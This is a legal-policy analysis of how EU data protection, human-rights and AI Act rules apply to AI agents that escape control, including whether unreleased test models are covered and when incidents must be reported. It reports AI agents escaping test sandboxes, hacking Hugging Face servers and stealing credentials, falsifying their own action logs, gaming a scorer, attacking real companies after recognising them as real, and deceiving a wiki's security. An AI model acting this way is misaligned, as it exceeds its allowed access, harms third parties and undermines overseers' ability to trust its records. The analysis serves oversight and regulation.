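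Some failures of control involve no personal data, for example when an agent copies its own model to a spare server or hides its abilities from testers. Nannini and colleagues list the laws that common types of agent are likely to trigger. They include the GDPR for customer service, recruitment, finance and marketing agents, but not for coding agents, which have the tools to enter other computers. A coding agent may come across personal data, but its ordinary work does not centre on it.

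The GDPR's definition of personal data could also become narrower, which would weaken every power described above. In December 2025, IHREC objected to a separate proposal to amend the definition so that data would not be personal for a company that cannot identify the person, even if others could.

### What Italy did

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has shown how fast these powers can work. The table lists three of the urgent orders it issued against AI services between 2023 and 2025.

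| Service | Urgent order | Main grounds | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replika, a companion chatbot | 2 February 2023 | Risks to children and vulnerable users, no age checks, no valid legal basis for using children's data | A fine of €5 million in April 2025 and a new investigation into how the company trained its model |
| ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | No legal basis for collecting training data, too little information for the people concerned, inaccurate answers, no age checks | OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored access on 28 April after making changes; a fine of €15 million in late 2024, which OpenAI challenged in court |
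| DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot | 30 January 2025 | An inadequate reply to questions about its use of personal data | An investigation; the app had already disappeared from Italian app stores |

In the DeepSeek case, the Garante issued an order two days after its first questions. The companies behind the chatbot had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. Few product inspectors could have acted as quickly, because they usually have to evaluate the product first.

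The grounds for the orders were less suited to loss of control. The Garante criticised what the chatbots told people, especially children, but none of the cases was about a system that had escaped its operator's control. OpenAI regained access to the Italian market after it improved its notices and added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. Those changes would not stop an agent from breaking into a server. The orders also protected only people in Italy, while the same models kept running elsewhere.

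Repeating the ChatGPT order would also be harder today because OpenAI has since set up its European business in Ireland. In 2023 it had no establishment in the EU, so any national authority could act against it. The GDPR gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority of the country where a company has its main establishment, so the speed of a permanent response now depends largely on the Irish authority. Other authorities can still take urgent measures, but only on their own territory and for at most three months.

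### What privacy authorities say about agents

The Irish Data Protection Commission has begun to deal with AI agents. In September 2026 it published a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, and its announcement described a significant increase in AI-related work (Data Protection Commission, 2026). It also expects more cases that involve agents (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*).

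The Data Protection Commission set out its most detailed position so far on 4 December, in *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026). The commission worried that an agent with access to someone's email can read the messages of other people, who probably don't know the agent exists. Several companies had planned to train their models on private messages that agents collected. After weeks of talks, the commission got them to commit not to do so, before the training began and without a formal ban. A data protection authority can therefore prevent harm as well as punish it.

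The privacy authority's statement is about agents' access to messages and what companies do with the data that agents collect. It does not discuss agents that exceed their instructions, although the authority left room to examine other data protection problems with agents later. On the same day, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission, the AI Act's central supervisor, was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

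Other authorities have come somewhat closer to the question of control. In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned against using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a person's computer, on systems that hold sensitive data. It was concerned about security, including the danger that outsiders could take over the agent. Nannini and colleagues report that the EDPS describes agentic AI as systems that pursue goals with limited human interaction and can plan and coordinate actions in changing environments. That description includes the autonomy that makes agents hard to supervise, but it creates no new duties.

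In a joint opinion on the Omnibus proposal, summarised on Mondaq, the EDPS and the board of EU data protection authorities also called for a clear role alongside the AI Office in supervising AI. The adopted Article 75 gives the Office only a general duty to consult the authorities involved in applying the Act, "where appropriate".

### A duty to protect life

Human-rights law may cover more than data protection law. The European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights interprets, obliges states to respect life and private life. It can also oblige them to protect people from dangers that others create.

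The leading case is *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher became obsessed with a pupil, wounded him and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. The Court held that a state can violate the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person from someone else's crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. It found no such failure by the police, but the test has shaped the law since.

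*Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) extended the reasoning to dangerous activities. Methane exploded at a rubbish tip near Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities. The Court required states to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of such activities. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), an association of older women complained about climate change, a danger that no single party causes. The Court held that the right to private life entitles people to effective state protection from the serious effects of climate change on their lives and health. It found that Switzerland had failed to set up an adequate framework, partly because it had not quantified limits on its emissions.

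Together, the judgments support a serious argument that fundamental-rights authorities should consider loss of control. Companies are running agents that can act outside human control, and some of these agents have already done so. The European Commission lists loss of control as a risk that developers must address, so governments can hardly call it unforeseeable. If it could kill people or seriously damage their health, states must regulate it before it does. Fundamental-rights authorities are part of the state and exist to protect these rights. On this view, a body that declines to consider loss of control because its founding law does not use the term has misunderstood its purpose.

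The argument is weakest where it moves from the state's duty to an agency's powers. The Convention obliges the state as a whole, and the state chooses which of its bodies will do the work. The *Osman* test covers only measures "within the scope of their powers", so it assumes that another law has already given the authorities those powers. Similarly, Article 51 of the EU Charter provides that the Charter creates no new powers or tasks for the EU. If a data protection authority ordered a company to retrain a model because it might one day endanger lives, with no personal data involved, the company would probably win in court.

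The comparison with climate change has limits too. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the Court could rely on decades of scientific assessments and on targets that states had already accepted. Researchers disagree far more about the likelihood of a catastrophic loss of control, and there is no agreed measure comparable to an emissions limit. The *Osman* test fits even less well, because nobody can identify the victims in advance. An agent that controls hospital equipment and has already ignored a stop command is a much easier case than a model that might become dangerous after further training.

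The argument is therefore more useful for interpreting existing powers than for creating new ones. A market surveillance authority could cite the judgments when deciding whether an agent presents a risk to fundamental rights under Article 79. A human-rights institution could use them to advise parliament or, where national law allows, to support a case against the government for failing to regulate. IHREC does not ask for a larger role than this. It wanted the official guidance to avoid implying that Article 77 bodies would acquire general powers to enforce AI law.

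### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation that includes the Strasbourg court, has also written a treaty on AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024, and states outside Europe can join. It enters into force after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

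The treaty makes explicit some duties that otherwise have to be argued from case law. Its parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and they can act before anyone is harmed. They must also consider whether some uses require a moratorium or a ban. The treaty generally exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which an agent breaks into a hospital's network could well meet that condition.

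Articles 14 and 26 matter most for supervisors. As Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler explain, Article 14 requires states to ensure that relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and reaches the bodies authorised to see it. Article 26 requires states to have effective oversight mechanisms with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. If these mechanisms are separate from existing human-rights bodies, they must cooperate effectively with those bodies where practicable. An early draft would have required national supervisory authorities for AI, but the final text leaves the form of oversight to each state, and Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler find its mechanisms rather vaguely described.

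The treaty does not mention loss of control, and a data protection authority could not use it as a legal basis for shutting down an agent. But the treaty strengthens the authority's case when it asks its government for engineers or a wider mandate. States have considerable freedom in how they respond, especially towards private companies, where they may apply the treaty's obligations directly or take other appropriate measures. The treaty creates no court. Governments report on their actions to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations.

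## Whether the law covers models still in testing

Like the Council of Europe's treaty, the AI Act exempts research, but whether the Act applies depends mainly on whether a company has put its AI on the market. This distinction became urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Some of the models involved had never been on sale.

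### Why product law starts at the market

Product law mostly does not regulate products still in development, for practical reasons. A prototype changes from week to week, so an inspector has nothing stable to check. Customers cannot buy it yet, and other laws protect the workers who handle it. A car maker, for example, can crash unfinished cars on its own track, provided that the cars it eventually sells are safe. A fence keeps the public away from those tests, but an AI agent that reaches the internet during a test can harm strangers long before anyone can buy it.

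Wernick and Meding (2025) explain in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that a provider's duties under the AI Act begin when it places a system or model on the market or puts a system into service. Supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity counts as placing it on the market, even if nobody pays. Putting a system into service means its first use for its intended purpose, which can include use inside the company that built it. The Act defines putting into service only for systems, so a model on its own normally comes under the Act when it is placed on the market.

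Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Wernick and Meding read this exemption narrowly and would exclude from it any system that may also serve product development. A commercial laboratory exploring which abilities to build into its next product would struggle to show that science was its only purpose.

Article 2(8) is more useful to companies because it excludes any research, testing or development activity that takes place before the system or model goes on the market or into service. Other EU law, such as the GDPR, still applies to that activity.

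The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Wernick and Meding find this wording vague because the Act does not specify when a company is using a model for research. They mainly worry that the Act will apply to academics who publish models alongside their papers. The incidents of 2026 raise the opposite worry, that it will not cover companies whose unreleased models cause damage.

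### Tests in real-world conditions

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57) defines this as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. Trying out a triage system on real hospital patients would be an example. The developer of a high-risk system must either meet the Act's conditions for such trials, including a written test plan, or run the trial in a scheme that an authority supervises.

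This exception probably doesn't cover a model on its own. Although Article 2(8) mentions both systems and models, the definition of real-world testing mentions only systems, and a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to test. The exception can cover an agent, because an agent counts as a system.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in closed environments called sandboxes. For the test, it switched off some of the safeguards used in its commercial products to measure the most the models could do. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks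 the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they shared a service for installing software. From May onwards, some agents in training used it to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes several warnings before the attack. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Engineers repaired it and closed the gaps they had found, but the managers in charge did not realise how significant the messages were. Testing resumed on 7 July.

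By the next day the agents were online again and had a new message board. On 10 July one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained credentials for the company's internal services, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private datasets, including a large file from a user's account. They also used accounts on four other services.

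OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI had at first reported that its models were trying to get the test's solutions, but the investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already obtained their codes by cheating, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had done so. The scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

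The investigation also found deceptive behaviour: at least a fifth of the agents in the sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that had been successfully falsified. The falsifications were small, and in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. But a supervisor trying to reconstruct the attack would have to use the same records.

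The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. It announced the connection publicly on 21 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

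In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind one of its commercial products, and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it clarified that the more capable model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The difference matters for the AI Act because a pre-release model is on its way to the market, while a prototype may never reach it. The technical report confirms that the prototype did most of the work in the attack. It also mentions another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra. Agents running this internal model regained administrator access to the software service inside OpenAI on 19 July.

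### Anthropic's three break-ins

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for incidents and found six that had led to break-ins at three organisations. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In these tests, too, Claude had to find a hidden code, this time in a fictional company's network. The instructions said that everything was a simulation and that Claude had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, so Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

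| Model | What it did | What happened when there were signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target; took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data | It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems; took a security company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems | It reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
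| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything and might never have found out without the review.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, because Claude was doing what the test required while mistaken about where it was. This is convincing for the research model, which stopped, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after identifying a real company in its reasoning. The distinction affects what a supervisor should demand, because a company can fix a wrong network setting in an afternoon but must train the model further to change how it behaves when it discovers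 such a mistake.

### What the Commission has done

The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August, after both companies had made their disclosures. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* that Brussels had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a corporate blog.

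On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that week that the requests also covered copyright, so they were broader than an inquiry into the break-ins.

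The European Commission's independent experts discussed incidents of loss of control at a special meeting on 9 October, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the same day that existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. It is hard to tell how far these requests went beyond those of August. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Virkkunen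 told the experts on 9 October that the first requests already covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month, or the decision could be delayed until January. The Commission had also asked whether the break-ins affected any organisations based in the EU. The procedure for such cases has been in place since 10 August, when the regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* came into force.

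### The argument that the exemption applies

Lawyers doubted in October that the Commission could act at all, because the AI Act's research exemption covers testing. The text of the Act supports them on the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. Article 2(8) exempts the testing of models that have not yet been placed on the market, and OpenAI had not placed this one on the market. Under Article 3(63), such a model does not count as a general-purpose AI model, so the rules on systemic risk do not apply to it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, raised the same doubt about the EU's reporting rules in August.

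The Commission might respond that a test which reaches 41 real servers has taken place in real-world conditions. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, with the aim of checking that it conforms to the Act. OpenAI intended its agents to stay in a sandbox, and they left it. The argument is slightly stronger for Anthropic's tests, because the machines were online from the start, although Anthropic did not know this. Even if the argument succeeded, the Commission would gain little, because the Act's detailed conditions for real-world tests concern high-risk systems, and an agent in a hacking exercise is unlikely to be one.

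The lawyers also need a narrow view of what counts as placing a model on the market. The examples in the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models include offering a model for download or through an app. Based on recital 97 of the Act, they also include using a model internally, if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. OpenAI can reply that only a small number of its staff used the prototype, and only for research. The Commission could point to the private data that the agents copied, but it would have to show that people in the EU were affected. It would also have to extend an example about ordinary internal use to cover an accident.

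The Code of Practice is a smaller problem for the lawyers' argument. It contains commitments that apply while a model is still in development, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. But the Code is voluntary, so it cannot extend the Act to models the Act does not cover.

If the lawyers are right, a company can keep its most dangerous model outside the AI Office's authority by never selling it. Exempting unsold products makes sense for a car that never leaves the test track, but much less for a model that has already attacked another company.

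### The argument that the duty covers development

The opposing argument concerns the company rather than the individual model. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell advanced models in the EU, so they have duties as providers. People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that, despite the exemption, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

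Article 55 provides the best support for applying the law to models still in testing. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, whether they arise from a model's "development", its release on the market or its use. The mention of development suggests that legislators were concerned with more than what happens after release. Recital 114 adds that providers should take appropriate measures along the model's entire lifecycle. Article 55 also requires adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A provider that runs these tests in a sandbox that fails to contain the model is arguably performing a legal duty badly.

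Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that gives it its basic abilities, and anything the same provider does to it afterwards counts as work on the same model. The Code asks signatories to assess systemic risk continuously, with lighter checks at set points during development. These checks should pick up evidence such as an escape noticed in late May, followed by an alert in June that did not stop the test.

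OpenAI's conduct gives the argument some support. Euractiv reported that the company had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, though a cautious company may do so without accepting that the law requires it.

The argument is again weakest at Article 3(63), because neither a recital nor the Commission's guidelines can overrule the definition. The word "development" in Article 55 may mean only that a provider must look for dangers that arose during the development of a model it now sells. On that reading, the Commission can examine how a model was developed once it is on the market, but no duties apply to a prototype that stays in the laboratory.

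### Which models the Commission could reach

GPT-5.6 Sol is the Commission's easiest case, and the Commission does not have to win this argument for every model. Article 2(8) covers only testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's first announcement contrasted Sol with a "pre-release" model, which suggests that Sol was already available. OpenAI could object that the version in the test lacked the usual safeguards and was therefore a different model. Under the guidelines, however, a provider does not create a new model by changing its own. The difficulty is that Sol played a minor part in the break-in, which the prototype led. Sol's agents repeated an attack technique and copied some private data.

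Whether the law covers Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 depends on whether each was on the EU market on the day of the test. If Opus 4.7 was, the Commission would have a stronger case against Anthropic than against OpenAI in one respect, because the model that did the most serious damage was itself a product.

The initial training of the unreleased models also matters. OpenAI describes the internal model from the Astra family as distinct because it went through different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. If it came from the same initial training run as Astra, the guidelines would treat both as one model, and the AI Office could examine the events of 19 July as part of Astra's history. The same would apply to the prototype if it shared its initial training with a model that OpenAI sells. OpenAI calls the prototype comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does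 not show whether the two shared initial training. The AI Office can ask OpenAI, and the answer may matter more than any dispute about what counts as research.

The companies would still have two other objections. Article 55 concerns systemic risks at EU level, so they could argue that a few break-ins do not amount to one, especially if no European organisation suffered. This may be why the Commission asked where the victims were based. The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for events in April or July, because its power to fine providers of general-purpose models began only in August. The Commission would then have to show that the failure to assess the risk continued after that date, which is harder now that both companies have tightened their testing.

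National market surveillance authorities are in a weaker position than the AI Office. Article 55 gives them no duties to enforce, and an agent that nobody has sold or put into service is not yet a product on their market. Data protection authorities do not face this obstacle, because the GDPR can apply even when there is no product. If the database rows that Opus 4.7 reached included personal data, and the case falls within the GDPR's territorial scope, an authority could ask Anthropic why a test gave the model access to them.

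## When companies must report an incident

An authority can ask such a question only if it knows about the test. Product inspectors can buy a suspect charger in a shop and take it apart, but the evidence of an agent's misbehaviour is usually in the logs of the company that ran it. AI supervisors therefore depend heavily on what companies tell them. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly determines what companies must report.

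### The four harms

Under Article 3(49), which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes in full, a serious incident is an event or malfunction involving an AI system that causes at least one of these harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
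- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has happened, but the Act's definition of risk also covers harm that might happen. A national authority can therefore open a case about a danger that no company had to report. If the hospital agent from the earlier example reorders the waiting list and every patient still gets treatment in time, there is no serious incident. There probably is one if a delay keeps a patient in hospital longer, because the draft guidance counts a prolonged hospital stay as serious harm to health.

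The Act does not define a plain "incident". The examples in the Commission's draft include misclassifications, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour", which would cover most of what agents did wrong in 2026. But the draft confirms that companies do not have to report an incident unless it is serious.

The draft defines causation broadly. A malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it, even if a person made the final decision, such as a doctor who relied on a wrong analysis of a scan. The requirements for severity are much stricter. A disruption of infrastructure is irreversible if, for example, a facility has to be rebuilt or essential records are permanently lost, so a power cut that engineers repair the same day would not count. Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should in any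 case exceed 5% of the purchase price.

The Act does not say that an infringement of fundamental rights must be "serious" to be reportable, but the Commission interprets it that way. In its view, companies should only have to report infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. They would not have to report an agent that reads one person's private messages. A court might disagree with the Commission, since legislators did not include this condition.

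### Two reporting routes

Article 73 applies to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the state where the incident occurred, or to the AI Office if the Office supervises the system. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the text. These reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

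Article 55 does not specify how many days companies have to report an incident. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, who chaired the drafting groups, set deadlines in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), but these bind only companies that have signed the Code.

| Event | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) |
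| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that also harms the collective interests of people in several EU states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

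These deadlines are outer limits under Article 73. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and it may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first telling the authorities. For an agent, this could rule out retraining the model overnight, because investigators would then examine a model that behaves differently from the one that failed.

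The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report and notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the incident infringed fundamental-rights law, the authority must also inform the bodies listed under Article 77.

Article 73 will cover few incidents until the first high-risk rules apply in December 2027, so the main reporting duty until then is in Article 55.

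The Code's deadlines start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them. A signatory has to update its first report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The five-day deadline, which applies to cybersecurity breaches, is the most relevant to loss of control. The Code includes cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" in this category, which covers a model that copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage. Cybersecurity breaches are not among the four harms in Article 3(49). Under the Code, a company would have five days to report an agent that copied itself to a spare server, even if nobody was harmed.

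A company could dispute this. Under the Code's glossary, the AI Act's definitions take priority, so a breach might count only if it also led to one of the four harms. The deadline would then only speed up reports that the company already had to make. But under the Code, signatories should interpret its terms in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A model exfiltrating its own weights is a very clear sign of that risk, which is a reason to count the breach even if none of the four harms followed.

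### What the template asks about near misses

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for reports under Article 55, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). As act legal explains, it asks for nine items:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm and the victims;
3. the chain of events;
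4. the model involved;
5. the available evidence of the model's involvement;
6. the company's response;
7. any action the company recommends to the authorities;
8. an analysis of the root cause;
9. any connected patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies therefore report near misses on the template only once a serious incident has followed. Even then, the first report has to cover only the first seven items. Companies can leave near misses for an update or the final report, so the AI Office may learn of these warning signs months after the incident.

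Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that near misses have other uses in the Code. They can require a company to reassess its safety framework, they help it identify risks, and they are a ground for updating its Model Report. Hennis, a compliance trainer, compares this to a second tier of reporting that has a much lower threshold and that the Act never mentions.

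In the Model Report, a company explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The company must give the Office access to an updated version within five business days of confirming it, so the Office can learn of a near miss even if no serious incident has occurred. Deception, which the Code defines to include a model detecting a test and deliberately underperforming, does not trigger an incident report either. But a company that discovers its tests gave a false picture of the model has grounds to update the Model Report, and the Office can learn of the deception that way.

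This update is slower than an incident report and leaves more to the company's discretion. The company decides whether the near miss has materially undermined its earlier reasoning, and it only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time".

### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports that they left about 18,000 messages. The agents had permission to read the site but not to post on it. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that they got around the restrictions and deceived the site's security systems, apparently to collect tips about the program they were running under.

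The agents used a dormant German wiki to pass messages to one another for two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* recounts that outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had pursued something the company didn't want. Reuters had found that the company's leadership knew about the incident for weeks before disclosing it.

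On 7 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report. He did not say when it had arrived or which provision it fell under. He described the incident as a loss of control over AI agents and said that the Commission took it very seriously.

It is much harder to say which rule required OpenAI to report the incident. The agents were probably not a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not apply. The remaining candidates are Article 55 and the Code, whose triggers fit the case as follows.

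**Death or harm to health.** Nobody died, and there is no sign that anyone fell ill.

**Critical infrastructure.** A disused programmers' wiki does not provide an essential service.

Hennis found no published account of a breach of the relevant laws protecting fundamental rights. Some old posts may contain personal data, but under the Commission's narrow reading the infringement would also have to be large-scale. That reading comes from guidance on Article 73, so it can help interpret Article 55 but doesn't settle its meaning.

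**Property or the environment.** Of the four harms, this one comes closest to applying. Someone who wanted to use the wiki for programming would first have had to clear away thousands of messages from agents. But an administrator can normally delete posts, and hardly anyone was using the site. Hennis considers this far from serious harm to property.

**Cybersecurity breach.** The Code's extra trigger fits best, because the agents got past security measures on someone else's site. Whether the breach was serious is debatable, since they stole nothing and the Code's glossary does not define how serious a breach has to be. If the trigger applied, OpenAI had five days to report from when it learned of its model's involvement. Its leadership knew weeks before the public did, so whether the company met the deadline depends on the date of its report.

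It is also unresolved whether Article 55 applies to models that nobody has placed on the market. The Next Web reports that neither OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly addressed this question for the wiki agents.

OpenAI may have decided that reporting was the safer choice. Signatories to the Code recognise that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it less risky to report a doubtful case. OpenAI had also just conceded that its incident reporting needed to improve, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). It would have been awkward to argue in the same week that the wiki incident fell below the legal threshold. Hennis makes a similar point. The explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the Commission received the report partly because of the publicity. A less prominent company with the same facts could have read the definition literally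 and not reported the incident.

### Misbehaviour that harms nobody

In the wiki case, the Commission's spokesperson spoke of lost control, but none of the Act's four harms clearly occurred. The Next Web concludes that unintended model behavior with no concrete consequence "has no obvious reporting clock". OpenAI promised its own disclosure framework within weeks, but a company can rewrite such a framework at any time.

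The break-in at Hugging Face was easier to classify because the agents took credentials and private data. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act made that incident reportable but may not cover future ones. The two cases differ mainly in what the agents found once inside. In both, agents got round restrictions and used outside systems to communicate or gather information. An engineer trying to prevent the next break-in would want to know about the wiki incident, perhaps more than about the stolen files, because it came first. If the AI Office had heard about the wiki incident in May, it could have asked OpenAI about its containment about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The office could not yet have enforced an answer, but OpenAI would have had to explain itself to an outside body.

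### Incidents that the company does not notice

A reporting deadline that starts when someone becomes aware of an incident has no effect while the incident goes unnoticed. Neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office caught the wiki takeover, and Anthropic discovered the earliest of its break-ins only about three months after it happened.

The Code tries to make companies look for incidents. It lists monitoring methods, including watching public forums and social media for patterns of use, which Hennis observes could have revealed the wiki takeover. Signatories must also consider police reports, press coverage and incident databases, and tell outsiders where they can report. But the monitoring methods are only examples, so a company can choose others. The Code also defines post-market monitoring as starting when a model goes on the market, which leaves out agents still in training.

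The rules also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents and trigger more reporting deadlines than one that barely looks, so the less careful company will appear safer. Agents that tamper with their own records, as some did in the Hugging Face attack, make the problem worse because even a thorough search may find nothing. The best remedy in the current rules is probably the general duty in Article 55 to keep track of serious incidents. The AI Office could argue that a company that did not look has breached this duty, but it would first have to learn of the incident from someone else.

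### Why not report everything?

The Commission argues in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* that without the threshold, authorities would receive a flow of information about incidents that need no action or attention from them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites hospital studies in which fewer than 1% of safety events caused serious injury and 82% caused none. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, an office that now receives ten reports of serious harm would receive more than a thousand reports under a rule that covered every event.

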